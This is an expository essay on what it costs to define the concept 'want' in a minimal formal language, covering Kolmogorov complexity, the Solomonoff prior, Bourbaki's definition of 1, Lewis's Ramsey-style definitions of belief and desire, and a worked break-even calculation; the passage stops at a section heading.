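# Defining "want" in a minimal language: what the concept costs and what it predicts

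## What does it cost to add a concept to a minimal language?

A minimal language is a formal language with very few basic symbols or operations, in which everything else has to be defined. Logicians use such languages to find out what mathematics rests on, and computer scientists use them to measure how much information a statement carries. "She wants coffee" is only three words in English, but a language of bare logic has no word for "she", "want" or "coffee". To translate the sentence, someone would first have to define what an agent is, what an outcome is and what it is for an agent to prefer one outcome to another, using only a few logical symbols. The translation may run to pages or far longer, so how simple the sentence is depends on the language used to measure it. This matters because a long tradition of thinking about evidence favours the simpler of two hypotheses, and "she wants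 coffee" is a hypothesis that predicts where she will go.

### Languages with almost nothing in them

First-order set theory is the standard example of a minimal language from logic. It has variables, the connectives "not" and "or", the quantifier "there is", an equals sign, and the sign ∈ for membership in a set. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms for this language universal because mathematicians can formulate all of mathematics within them. Numbers, functions and probabilities are all sets built up from the empty set.

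The lambda calculus is a language of functions from computer science. Every expression in it is a variable, a function that takes an input x and returns some expression (written λx, then the expression), or the application of one expression to another. It has no built-in numbers, truth values or "if", so a programmer has to construct them. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* gives the usual construction, in which True is the function λx λy. x, which takes two inputs and returns the first, and False is λx λy. y, which returns the second. "If b then p else q" then requires no additions to the language, because applying b to p and q returns p when b is True and q when b is False. Combinatory logic removes even the variables and uses only two operators, K and S, where K x y gives x and S x y z gives x z (y z). The operator K is the same function as True.

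A programmer can write any computable procedure in either of these function languages. So if some procedure could pick out wants from a lower-level description of the world, "want" can be defined in either language, but we can't infer from this how long the definition would be.

### What a definition changes

An explicit definition introduces a new term by equating it with an expression already in the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the two conditions that logicians traditionally impose. Conservativeness requires that the definition not make anything provable in the old vocabulary that was not provable before. Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the new term have a provably equivalent sentence without it. A definition that meets both conditions adds no expressive power, so speakers could already say, at greater length, anything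 they can say with an explicitly defined "want".

The ordered pair is an example. Sets are unordered, so {x, y} and {y, x} are the same set, but mathematicians also need pairs in which order counts. They define ⟨x, y⟩ as {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes two pairs identical exactly when their first members match and their second members match, which is what mathematicians need from pairs. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which they don't need, but the encyclopedia does not count this against the definition. Carnap called this kind of definition an explication. It has to preserve what a concept is used for and may ignore the rest of its ordinary meaning. A definition of "want" in logical terms will need the same freedom to leave out some of the word's ordinary meaning.

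A definition must meet stricter requirements than shorthand. For example, "x is G" can be defined as "x is greater than 3 and less than 10". If the 3 is replaced with a variable y that doesn't appear on the left-hand side, the result is still harmless as shorthand, and mathematicians often suppress variables this way. But it fails as a definition, because 5 is G when y is 4 and is not G when y is 7, which leads to a contradiction. A definition of "want" that left open whose beliefs it refers to, or which options the agent had, would fail for the same reason. Whitehead and Russell called the definitions in their *Principia Mathematica* typographical conveniences, but they also held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Definitions*, that a definition can contain "an analysis of a common idea". Both remarks are true, because finding the right definition may take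 insight, even though adding it to the language only changes how long statements are.

### The arithmetic of abbreviation

Take a phrase of n symbols that a text uses k times. Written out each time, it costs nk symbols. Alternatively the writer can define a name of m symbols, which takes n + m symbols once, and then use the name k times for km more. The definition pays when

k > (n + m) / (n − m).

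If a phrase has 5 symbols and its name has 2, defining the name shortens the text once the phrase is used three times (13 symbols against 15). If the phrase has 50 symbols, two uses are enough (56 against 100). Defining a name for a single use always makes the text longer. A long phrase is therefore worth naming if it recurs at all, so for a concept like "want", rare use is a bigger risk than a long definition.

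Adding a name also makes the existing names slightly longer to encode. In a code with 64 equally common names, each name takes 6 bits. With a 65th, each takes about 6.02 bits, so adding a concept that goes unused makes descriptions longer overall.

The large savings come from definitions that use earlier definitions. Let d₁ stand for "aa", d₂ for "d₁d₁", and so on. Twenty such definitions take 60 symbols, and d₂₀ stands for 1,048,576 letters. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats ordinary place notation as the original example. With names for ten and a hundred, 365 takes 14 tokens (three hundreds, six tens, five ones) instead of 365 strokes. The paper proves that even if the number of names grows only with the logarithm of the numbers they must cover, expressions of a given length can represent exponentially larger numbers.

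They then looked for the same pattern in MathLib, a library of several hundred thousand definitions and theorems in the proof language Lean. For each entry they counted the tokens as written and the primitive terms that result from fully expanding every reference. Typical entries are about 50 to 120 tokens long at any depth in the library, while the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. One entry of 7 tokens expands to 10⁴⁸ primitives, and the longest to about 10¹⁰⁴. The written counts are somewhat too low, because a command that triggers a long automatic proof step counts as one token, but correcting for this would barely change a gap of forty-odd orders of magnitude. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) measures something narrower, the chain of definitions that the checker may have to unfold, as when power unfolds to multiplication and multiplication to addition. Half of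 the ordinary definitions have chains of seven layers or fewer, and the deepest, in measure theory, has sixty.

Definitions shorten texts that have repeated structure, and most possible texts have none. Place notation works because only the number of strokes matters. For strings in which order matters and any symbol can follow any other, Aksenov and colleagues prove that even a much larger stock of names extends the reach of short expressions by only a constant factor, because there are far more strings than short expressions. They argue that human mathematics belongs to the small portion of cases where definitions help. We would have to study human behaviour, and not just the definition of "want", to learn whether the same is true of "want".

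### Bourbaki's number 1

A famous calculation shows why it is a mistake to treat a concept's expanded length as its true cost and its short name as a trick. Nicolas Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians writing under one pen name, set out in the 1930s to rebuild mathematics on set theory. They suggested that their definition of the number 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols to write out in full. Mathias (2002), in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929*, found that it takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, plus 1,179,618,517,981 links to show which symbols belong together.

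The cause is a single design choice, which Mathias, in *Hilbert, Bourbaki and the scorning of logic*, considers a bad one. Instead of a basic sign for "there is", Bourbaki's language has an operator τ, where τx(R) denotes some x of which R is true, if any exists. "There is an x such that R" then becomes "R is true of τx(R)", and writing this out means copying all of R, with a τ in front, into every place where x stood. If R has L symbols and x occurs in it j times, the result has L(j + 1) symbols. The copying also multiplies the occurrences of the other variables, so the next quantifier has more places to fill. For example, "x ∈ y" has three symbols, "there is a y such that x ∈ y" has six, and adding "there is an x" in front brings the total to eighteen. Bourbaki's definition of 1 nests many more quantifiers than that.

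A seemingly minor change in later editions made the expanded definition of the number 1 much longer. The 1954 text treated the ordered pair as a basic sign, while later editions defined it as {{x}, {x, y}}. Solovay (1998), in a letter to Mathias, reported that a program had computed the length as about 4.5 × 10¹² symbols with the basic sign and about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ with the definition. If expanded length were the cost of a concept, the cost of the number 1 would have risen by a factor of some 10⁴¹ between editions. It would also have come to far exceed that of the general notion of a Cartesian product (the set of all pairs drawn from two given sets), which takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ symbols in the same system.

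The definition of the number 1, by contrast, fits in a few pages of Haskell. The GitHub user pqnelson wrote a program that builds the later version from named parts: the empty set, the set with one given member, subset, ordered pair and cardinal number. It defines 1, in effect, as the cardinal number of the set whose only member is the empty set. The program also calculates the length of the full expansion, and its result matches Solovay's in all 55 digits. With a short routine for carrying out the substitutions, it could in principle print the whole term, though no computer would last long enough to finish. The 10⁵⁴ symbols measure the paper and time the expansion would take, but the definition contains no more information than the program does.

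Once the parts are defined, (1) takes only one more line. The cost of a concept depends on what the rest of the description already needs. If an account of human behaviour already uses "agent" and "outcome" for other purposes, the cost of "want" includes only what it adds.

### Counting in bits

Kolmogorov complexity makes this way of counting exact. Fix a reference machine U, which is a universal computer or, equivalently, a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

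K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A string that repeats "01" a million times is two million bits long, but a short loop prints it, so its complexity is much smaller than its length. A typical record of two million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand of any given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

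The definitions are part of the program, so K includes the length of each one, but only once. In the lambda calculus, a program defines w by applying a function to the expression that w stands for. The function takes w as its input and uses w wherever the rest of the program needs the concept. The expression therefore appears once, and each use adds one variable. Familiar objects can also have short programs in a minimal language. tromp shows that the complexity of the lambda calculus numeral for n is at most the length of a binary code for n plus 139 bits. A trillion needs about 40 binary digits and a few more to mark where the code ends, so the bound is around 200 bits, even though the language has no built-in numbers. Different reference machines give different counts, and how much that matters for "want" is a separate question.

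Program length bears on belief through the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter present it as a reconciliation of two old rules, Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence and Ockham's to prefer the simplest. The prior keeps every program and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. If P_p(x) is the probability that program p assigns to the data x, the prior predicts with the mixture

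M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) · P_p(x), summed over all programs p,

and its probability that the next bit is 1, after data x, is M(x1) / M(x). Suppose two programs of 100 and 110 bits both fit the data perfectly so far and disagree about the next bit. The shorter one has 1,024 times the weight, so if these were the only two in play, the mixture would back it with a probability of 99.9%.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare the Solomonoff prior to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, describing it as universal for prediction in the way set theory is for proof. The length of a definition of "want" matters more under the Solomonoff prior, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting weight, while a longer definition in set theory leaves the theorems unchanged.

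The weight of a hypothesis depends on how many programs express it as well as how long they are, because the programs' weights add up. About a thousand programs of equal length together weigh as much as one program ten bits shorter. Many presentations ignore this and weight each hypothesis by its shortest program alone. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* instead uses the probability that random code yields the hypothesis, and argues that the two weightings differ. The shortest-program version has better mathematical properties and is the natural one for measuring how many bits a definition takes.

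What a concept gains has to be counted in the same unit as what it costs. Log loss does this. A prediction that gave probability q to what then happened costs −log₂ q bits. A forecaster who gives even odds on whether a woman leaving her office will turn left to the café or right to the station pays 1 bit whichever way she goes. One who gives the café 90% because she wants coffee pays 0.15 bits if she turns left and 3.3 if she turns right. A forecaster who had declared the right turn impossible would pay an infinite amount. Losses add up over a run of predictions, and the formula for M puts a ceiling on the total. Since M(x) is at least as large as any single term in its sum,

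−log₂ M(x) ≤ |p| − log₂ P_p(x) for every program p.

The mixture's log loss is therefore at most the length of a program plus that program's own log loss. A definition adds bits to |p| once, while the bits saved by better predictions accumulate as more data arrive. How much data it takes for the savings from "want" to exceed the added length depends on the length of an actual definition.

### An ideal that nobody can compute

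No machine can compute K or the Solomonoff prior. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that prints x, a machine would have to rule out every shorter program, including those still running, and Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs eventually stop. Some readers think this counts against the theory. In the comments under Yudkowsky's *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), gjm contrasts the theory with Claude Shannon's early work on chess. Shannon described a perfect player that would need an absurd but finite amount of computation, and a decent one he could have built. Solomonoff's predictor needs an infinite amount, and its obvious cut-down versions are still far beyond any computer that could exist.

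The same commenter thinks a weaker claim still holds: if two rival explanations are written as programs and each is made as short as possible, the shorter one is the better bet, other things being equal. Without that condition, a bad theory could win because a clever programmer wrote it more compactly. Incomputability makes the condition hard to check in practice. A working definition of "want" shows that the concept needs at most that many bits, but nobody can rule out in general that a shorter definition exists.

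## How can "want" be defined in simpler terms?

Economists define preference by what people choose. Philosophers usually define desire by what people are ready to do, and decision theorists give each outcome a score and add a rule for acting on the scores. Belief complicates all of these definitions, because what someone does depends on what she believes as well as on what she wants.

### Preference as a pattern of choices

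In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers by their choices, without making assumptions about their thoughts. In the theory of revealed preference that grew out of his proposal, a person prefers x to y if she picks x when she could have picked y.

A utility function can represent her choices only if they are consistent. Suppose she picks coffee over tea, tea over water and water over coffee. A utility function u would need u(coffee) > u(tea) > u(water) > u(coffee), and no numbers satisfy that. If she has chosen once from every pair in a finite set of options, and her choices contain no such cycle, then a utility function can represent them. An observer can score each option by how many others she chose it over, and in every pair she will have picked the option with the higher score. If she also chooses from larger menus, she has to pick the option that she chose over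 each of the others in pairs.

This condition rules out nearly all patterns of choice. Ten drinks make 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) possible patterns of choice between them. Only 10! of these, about 3.6 million, come from a ranking. It takes 45 bits to list her choices one by one, but only about 22 bits to state a ranking that implies them all. Finding out whether real people are this consistent requires data.

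The revealed-preference definition of "want" only works once someone has decided what counts as the same option. If coffee on Monday and coffee on Tuesday are different options, a person never faces the same pair of options twice. Her choices then can't be inconsistent, and her utility function can't be used to predict what she will choose on Wednesday. The definition also ignores mistakes. By this definition, a woman who picks up tea because she thinks it is coffee has revealed a preference for tea.

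### Desire as a disposition to act

Philosophers have mostly looked for something that lies behind a person's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from a simple theory that to want p is to be disposed to act so as to bring p about. Someone can have a disposition without acting on it, so Janet can want a mango while she is asleep or too lazy to go to the shop. But the theory counts too many dispositions as wants. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, even though she doesn't want to.

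The usual fix is to add beliefs to the definition. Robert Stalnaker's 1984 version, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), is roughly that to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true. This gives the right answer in the case of the cup of tea. If the woman's beliefs were true, the cup would hold coffee, so her reaching for it counts as wanting coffee.

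Some counterexamples remain in which a person fits the definition without having the want. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make her double fault, and whose nerves then make her serve that way, though she doesn't want to double fault. Graham Oddie describes Radioman, a case Atheist Ethicist also reports, in which a demon has put a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. Other cases suggest that the definition is too narrow. It seems possible to want pi to be a rational number, or to want never to have been born, though no action is suited to bringing these about.

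These objections matter less for prediction than for the ordinary meaning of "want". Wishing that pi were rational barely changes what anyone does, so a definition meant for forecasting can leave it out. Radioman is a more serious case, because a forecaster who thinks he wants radios to be on will expect him to cross the street to reach one or buy batteries for a dead one. If the chip only works within arm's reach, he will do neither. Someone who wants something will usually pursue it in many different ways, and a definition that leaves this out will count reflexes as wants.

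The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes rival theories on which wanting p is being disposed to take pleasure in p, believing that p is good, or having one's attention keep returning to reasons for p. These seem harder to express in a minimal language, because "pleasure", "good" and "reason" would each need a definition. Timothy Schroeder's theory is an exception. He holds that to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning, and a programmer can specify a learning rule without mental vocabulary. The drawback is that a creature unable to move or feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way.

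### A utility function joined to a planner

Decision theorists split the agent into two parts. The utility function u scores outcomes, and the planner turns those scores into a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. To want p more than q is then to have u(p) > u(q). An ideal planner chooses the act a with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ Pr(o | a) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o,

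where Pr(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if she does a.

Suppose the woman leaving her office values coffee at 10, an early train at 6, and getting no coffee at 0. If she is 90% sure that the café is open, walking there has an expected utility of 9, so she goes. If she is only 50% sure, it has an expected utility of 5, so she goes to the station.

People don't always take the better act, and a forecaster who assumes they do will incur an infinite log loss the first time they don't. A common alternative is a planner that chooses each act with a probability proportional to e^EU(a). With expected utilities of 9 and 6, the odds are e³ to 1 for the café, or a probability of about 95%. A planner can also include other errors and biases, but this makes its description longer. Different pairs of planner and utility function can therefore produce the same behaviour, which makes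 it hard to infer what people want from what they do.

### Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone wants

If the woman walks to the station, an observer can't conclude that she prefers the early train, because she may want coffee more but think the café is shut. The philosopher Bealer gives the general form of this objection. Believing that it will rain makes someone carry an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and wanting money makes someone do things that tend to get it only if they believe those things will work. Defining either "want" or "believe" in terms of behaviour therefore requires mentioning the other.

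Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach both raised this difficulty in 1957 against behaviourism, the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm began by noting that "The horse eats his oats" implies that there are oats, but saying that a horse wants to be fed doesn't imply that anyone will feed him. He argued that people can describe everything merely physical without sentences like the second, but that describing believing or wanting requires either such sentences or special terms that physical description doesn't need.

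He then examined attempts to refute this. Carnap had suggested defining what a word means to a speaker by the things the speaker is willing to apply it to. But a German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog will call it "Hund", so by this definition the word would cover the fox too. The obvious correction is to say that the word applies to whatever the speaker *believes* to be a dog, but "believes" is the kind of term the definition was supposed to avoid.

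Definitions of "sign" were no more successful. One proposal was that a bell is a sign of food to a dog if the bell affects the dog as food would. If sharing some effects is enough, every stimulus is a sign of every other, because all stimuli cause nerves to fire. If the bell must have all the same effects as food, it is a sign of food only if the dog starts eating it.

Schlosser, in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, reports that philosophers generally regard the circle as the most devastating objection to behaviourism. He also explains why adding exceptions doesn't help. If believing p means being disposed to assert p when asked, the definition needs an exception for people who don't want to reveal what they believe, and that exception uses the word "want". Replacing "would assert" with "is disposed to assert" avoids the counterexample, but it still misses the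 connection between belief and desire, which is part of what belief and desire are.

### Defining belief and desire together

David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, defined belief and desire at the same time. His method is a logical version of solving two equations for two unknowns. The equation x + y = 5 doesn't determine x or y, but together with x − y = 1 it gives x = 3 and y = 2.

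Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, introduces the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these names before, but they understand him because the names mean "whoever plays these parts". If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

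To put this formally, write the whole theory as one sentence T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new terms and every other word is already understood. Replacing the new terms with variables and adding "there are" in front gives the theory's Ramsey sentence,

∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ],

which contains none of the new terms and has the same consequences in the old vocabulary. Lewis then defines the new terms all at once:

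⟨t₁, …, tₙ⟩ = the unique ⟨x₁, …, xₙ⟩ such that T[x₁, …, xₙ].

For mental terms, the theory T consists of the platitudes that everyone knows about how perceptions, mental states and actions cause one another. A toy version for belief and desire might look like this:

⟨believing, wanting⟩ = the unique pair of relations ⟨x, y⟩ such that, for any person s, act a and propositions p and q,

(i) if q is true in plain view of s, then s tends to come to bear x to q; and

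(ii) if s bears y to p, and bears x to the proposition that doing a would bring about p, then s tends to do a.

Neither "believe" nor "want" appears in (i) or (ii), so the definition is no longer circular. "She wants coffee" now means that exactly one pair of relations fits the theory, and that she bears the second relation in that pair to her having coffee.

The toy version is too weak. A relation y that nobody bears to anything satisfies (ii) trivially, so more than one pair fits, and Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) treats terms in this position as naming nothing. Another platitude, such as that people act only when they believe the act will bring about something they want, would exclude the empty relation. Other unwanted pairs might require further platitudes. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* describes a trade-off in which a stronger theory is less likely to fit several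 things but more likely to fit nothing. Each platitude also takes bits to state, which matters in a minimal language.

Lewis's definition can be short even though there are endlessly many things to believe, because he treats belief as one relation between people and propositions and so needs only one variable for it. He also requires only that most of the platitudes hold, which allows for a few false ones. He states this requirement as a disjunction of all the conjunctions of most platitudes, which would be extremely long if written out. With 100 platitudes of which 90 must hold, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 90. But a program can count how many hold and compare the total with 90, so the length of the expanded formula doesn't affect the concept's cost, as with Bourbaki's number 1.

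Lewis's method still uses words that a language of bare logic lacks. His old vocabulary includes "because" and "it is a law that", and the toy version relies on "tends to". Defining "want" in such a language therefore requires adding causal vocabulary, unless the rest of the description already uses it. The variables also have to range over something inside the person. Schlosser argues that even a behaviourist can use Lewis's method, provided the variables stand for the physical bases of behavioural dispositions. Someone who has only a record of movements would have to posit such inner states.

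### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could settle what Karl believes and desires. He separates a general theory of persons from a particular theory of Karl. The general theory has blanks for a person's beliefs, desires and meanings, and filling them in for Karl gives the theory of Karl. That theory has to fit the physical facts and, more or less, the principles of the general theory.

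Two of the six principles bear most directly on desire. The Rationalization Principle requires that nothing else Karl might have done has higher expected utility than what he did, given the beliefs and desires in the blanks. This again treats Karl as an ideal planner. Lewis thinks decision theory only organises common-sense platitudes about preference and choice, so he doesn't regard the principle as an import from science. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what we think he ought to, allowing for his upbringing and evidence. It helps with cases such as a man who walks into a downpour without an umbrella. He might want to stay dry and believe the sun is shining, or believe it is raining and want to get wet. If he has been looking out of the window, Charity counts against the first reading.

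Rationalization is a short formula, but Charity is probably much longer. It refers to us, and Lewis's fuller version requires a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values that Karl roughly shares with us. "What we would want in his place" is a short phrase in English, but defining it in a minimal language would require spelling out a good part of human nature. Lewis had no reason to measure this length, since he was asking what makes it true that Karl wants something. He was also confident that the principles leave little room for different readings of Karl. If someone proved that two very different readings could both fit perfectly, he would conclude that some principles were still missing, and adding them would make the definition longer.

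### The view that WANT has no definition

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard hold that "want" can't be defined. Their theory, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage, proposes about 65 semantic primes, including WANT, THINK, KNOW and GOOD. These are meanings that every language has a word or phrase for and that can't be explained in simpler words. By their standard, a definition has to paraphrase a word in simpler words. Dictionaries fail this test because they define "want" as "desire" or "wish for" and then explain those words with "want". Stalnaker's definition also fails, because it uses "disposition", a word children understand years later than "want".

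The evidence that WANT is universal comes from comparing a few dozen languages, and it requires some judgement. Spanish *querer*, for example, can mean either "want" or "love", and the theory has to treat these as two meanings of one word. But even if WANT is universal, this is a claim about what speakers can explain to each other in words they already know. A definition in a minimal language has to pick out wants well enough for prediction, but it doesn't have to be easier to understand than the original word. People may be unable to define "want" because their brains process the concept automatically, but that processing can still be described, though the description may be long. A word can also be basic in every human language and still need a long definition in bare logic, because a short name doesn't show how much mental machinery a listener needs to understand it.

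### What the definition costs

In *Occam's Razor*, Yudkowsky argues that a program that simulates Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, is far shorter than one that simulates an intelligent, emotional mind. Norse villagers could explain lightning by saying that Thor, a powerful agent, was angry. To most people this sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations, which take years of mathematics to understand, but anger only seems simple because we don't see the neural circuitry that produces it.

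A commenter noticed that the argument depends on the word "emotional". If intelligence has a short mathematical core, as Yudkowsky seemed to the commenter to believe, then an intelligent god might be a cheap hypothesis, perhaps cheaper than modern physics with its long list of particles. In another thread, a commenter objected that nobody has any idea how to write a short program that recognises agents. Each of them is right about something, because they are pricing different things:

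total cost = general definition + recognition rule + the goals of each particular agent.

The general definition is the part that all agents share, such as "picks the act that best serves its goal". The recognition rule finds the agents, acts and outcomes in the raw data. A description includes the definition and the rule once, but must add goals for each agent it covers. This is roughly Lewis's distinction between the general theory of persons and the theory of Karl.

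The general definition may well be short. Nobody appears to have published a bit count for a planner or a universal agent in a minimal language, but a very small planner is easy to count by hand. Take the lambda calculus, and let w be a function from acts to outcomes, which stands in for the agent's beliefs, and u a function that scores outcomes as whole numbers. The expression

λu λw λa λb. u (w a) F (λx. b) (u (w b) F (λx. a)), where F is λf λg. g f,

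returns whichever of the acts a and b leads to the outcome with the higher score, and returns b if they tie. It works because a number n in the lambda calculus is a function that applies another function n times. The two scores take turns counting down, and the act whose score runs out first loses. In Tromp's binary code, with F written out in both places, the expression is 82 bits long. It handles only two acts and has no probabilities or errors, and each of these would add to the length. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff prior, also fits into a single equation, although no computer can run it. So the first commenter has a good case that the core of agency is cheap.

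Even so, the Thor hypothesis needs a long description. Another commenter replied that the god would have to want the world to behave as if the laws of electromagnetism held. A description of that want would have to contain those laws or something equivalent, so adding the god only makes the description longer. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about using a witch to explain the sequence 0101010101. Anyone who says the witch produced it still has to write out the sequence. A goal saves bits only if it takes fewer bits to describe than the behaviour it accounts for, as with the 22-bit ranking that replaces a list of 45 choices between drinks.

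The length of the recognition rule is the hardest to estimate. The commenter who raised the problem thought that people have complicated brain hardware for spotting agents, and that the closest thing computers had was image classifiers, which depend on huge numbers of learned weights. Neural networks have since become much better at this but also much larger, so they do not provide a short rule.

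An opponent in the same thread claimed that a short rule must exist. The rule would simulate a universe with simple laws until a superintelligence had taken it over, then ask the superintelligence which things are agents. The program would be short because simple laws have short descriptions. The commenter answered that someone would still have to specify where in that universe to look, how to put the question and how to read the reply, and that each of these could take a great many bits. The argument also proves too much, because a superintelligence could presumably recognise any other pattern too, and every concept anyone cares about would then have a short definition.

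Lewis points to a further difficulty in deciding what counts as an act. The path Karl's fingers follow and the force with which they press are physical facts, but whether he is signing a cheque depends partly on what he believes and wants. A recognition rule that lists cheque-signing among Karl's acts therefore already uses the concept of wanting. To avoid this, the rule has to start from the movements of his fingers.

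## When does a Solomonoff-style prior repay the cost?

A definition of "want" lengthens a program once, and every good prediction then earns back a little of that length. Bayes' rule gives the exact point at which the earnings cover the cost. After data x, the posterior weight of a program p is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the data, divided by the probability that the whole mixture gave to them:

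w(p | x) = 2^(−|p|) · P_p(x) / M(x).

To compare p with a rival program q, divide one posterior weight by the other, which cancels M(x). Then write L_p(x) for −log₂ P_p(x), the total log loss of p on the data, and take logarithms to base 2:

log₂ [w(p | x) / w(q | x)] = (|q| − |p|) + (L_q(x) − L_p(x)).

The log odds between two programs are the difference in their lengths plus the difference in their accumulated log loss, so a bit of program length counts as much as a bit of log loss. If p is 300 bits longer than q but its log loss on the data is 310 bits lower, the odds favor p by 10 bits, or 1,024 to 1.

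The break-even point is the amount of data at which the two differences cancel. If p is C bits longer than q and saves s bits per observation on average, it breaks even after

n = C / s

observations. From there on, the odds in favour of p double with every further bit it saves. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes Ray Solomonoff making this point in 1964: as the data get longer, the weight of the better of two predictors relative to the worse grows without limit. If s is zero or negative, the longer program never breaks even.

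It makes no difference whether someone thought of the concept before or after seeing the data. Bayesians have a standing puzzle about whether old evidence can support a hypothesis invented to fit it. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that under the Solomonoff prior, a new hypothesis gets a prior weight set by its length, and the old evidence counts as if the hypothesis had been considered from the start. No extra penalty for hindsight is needed, because a hypothesis that fits only by copying details from the data will be long and so already have a low weight.

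### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a person is in a room of 24 squares and can move north, south, east or west at each step. X, say a coffee machine, is somewhere in the room, and whenever she reaches it she starts again from another square. From every square, exactly one move is the best way to X. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

A program that knows nothing about her gives each move a probability of 1/4 and loses 2 bits a step. A program that uses "want" predicts the best move towards X and allows for a 5% error rate, so it gives that move 95% and divides the remaining 5% equally among the other three. It loses 0.074 bits when she makes the predicted move and 5.907 bits when she doesn't. If she really does err 5% of the time, it loses on average

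0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 5.907 ≈ 0.37 bits a step,

which is 1.63 bits less than guessing.

Suppose the general definition and the recognition rule together add 300 bits to the guessing program, and her goal adds 10, enough to pick one goal out of 1,024. The break-even point is then 310 bits / 1.634 bits per step, or about 190 steps. The odds change quickly around that point. With an average number of mistakes, the guessing program is still favored by about 58,000 to 1 after 180 steps, but the "want" program is favored by about 120,000 to 1 after 200. Each mistake beyond the expected nine or ten delays the break-even point by three or four steps.

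The less predictable she is, the longer it takes:

| Error rate | Bits lost per step | Bits saved per step | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.90 | 163 steps |
| 5% | 0.37 | 1.63 | 190 steps |
| 25% | 1.21 | 0.79 | 392 steps |
| 50% | 1.79 | 0.21 | 1,494 steps |

Even a concept that is wrong half the time eventually saves more bits than it adds to the program, because random guessing would be wrong three quarters of the time. But the program must assume roughly the right error rate. If it assumes 5% and she errs more than about a third of the time, it uses more bits than guessing would and never makes up for the bits the concept added.

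The figure of 300 bits may be far too low, since nobody has a good estimate of the recognition rule's length. But even if the rule took a million bits, the definition would break even with guessing after about 612,000 steps, or about a week of watching one person who moves once a second.

Guessing is a weak baseline, though. A table of her usual move from each of the 24 squares takes 2 bits per square, or 48 bits in all. With the same 5% error rate, this habit table breaks even against guessing after only 30 steps. As long as she stays in this room, the "want" program never makes up for being 262 bits longer than the table, because both lose 0.37 bits a step. The prior therefore favors "she has these habits" over "she wants coffee" by 2²⁶² to 1.

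### More rooms and more people

If she goes to a second room, where the walls and the coffee machine are in different places, her old habit table doesn't work and the program needs another 48-bit table. The "want" program stays at 310 bits. Tables for six rooms take 288 bits and tables for seven take 336, so "want" is the shorter description from the seventh room on.

This calculation assumes that her goal stays the same, that both programs have the same error rate, and that neither program's length includes the room maps. The last assumption favors "want" the most. A habit table doesn't need a map, but a program that contains only her goal can't predict which way she will go without one. If each map added 24 bits, one for each square that might be blocked, "want" would be shorter only from the thirteenth room on. If each map added 48 bits or more, it would never be shorter. Leaving out the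 maps is fair when the data already include the layout, or when the rest of the description needs it anyway, for example to predict what she will see.

The assumption about error rates matters more the longer she stays in each room. If people act from habit in familiar rooms, a table might predict her slightly better there. That advantage would grow with every step, while the length saved by using "want" would stay the same.

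The definition also carries over to other people. A second person with a different goal adds only 10 bits, because the general definition and the recognition rule are already in the program, and her moves earn those bits back in 7 steps. If an observer watches k people for n steps each, "want" breaks even against guessing when

1.634 · k · n = 300 + 10k.

"Want" saves as many bits as it adds once one person has taken 190 steps, ten people have taken 25 each, or a hundred have taken 8 each. The number can't fall below 7 steps per person, because each person's goal also takes bits to specify, and those have to be saved too. The advantage over habit tables grows faster, since each person needs a separate table for each room. Three people in three rooms need nine tables, which take 432 bits, while "want" takes 330.

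In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) extends Solomonoff's predictor from one long sequence to datasets of separate sequences, such as the records of many people. Young proves that the extended predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the true source by less than a fixed number of bits, which depends on the source's weight in the prior. The extra loss per sequence therefore goes to zero as the number of sequences grows. In the example, the 300 shared bits come to 30 bits per person for ten people and 0.3 bits per person for a thousand. The 10 bits for each goal don't shrink. If goals vary at random from person to person, even a predictor that knew the true source would have to learn each one by watching.

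### A new goal for every act

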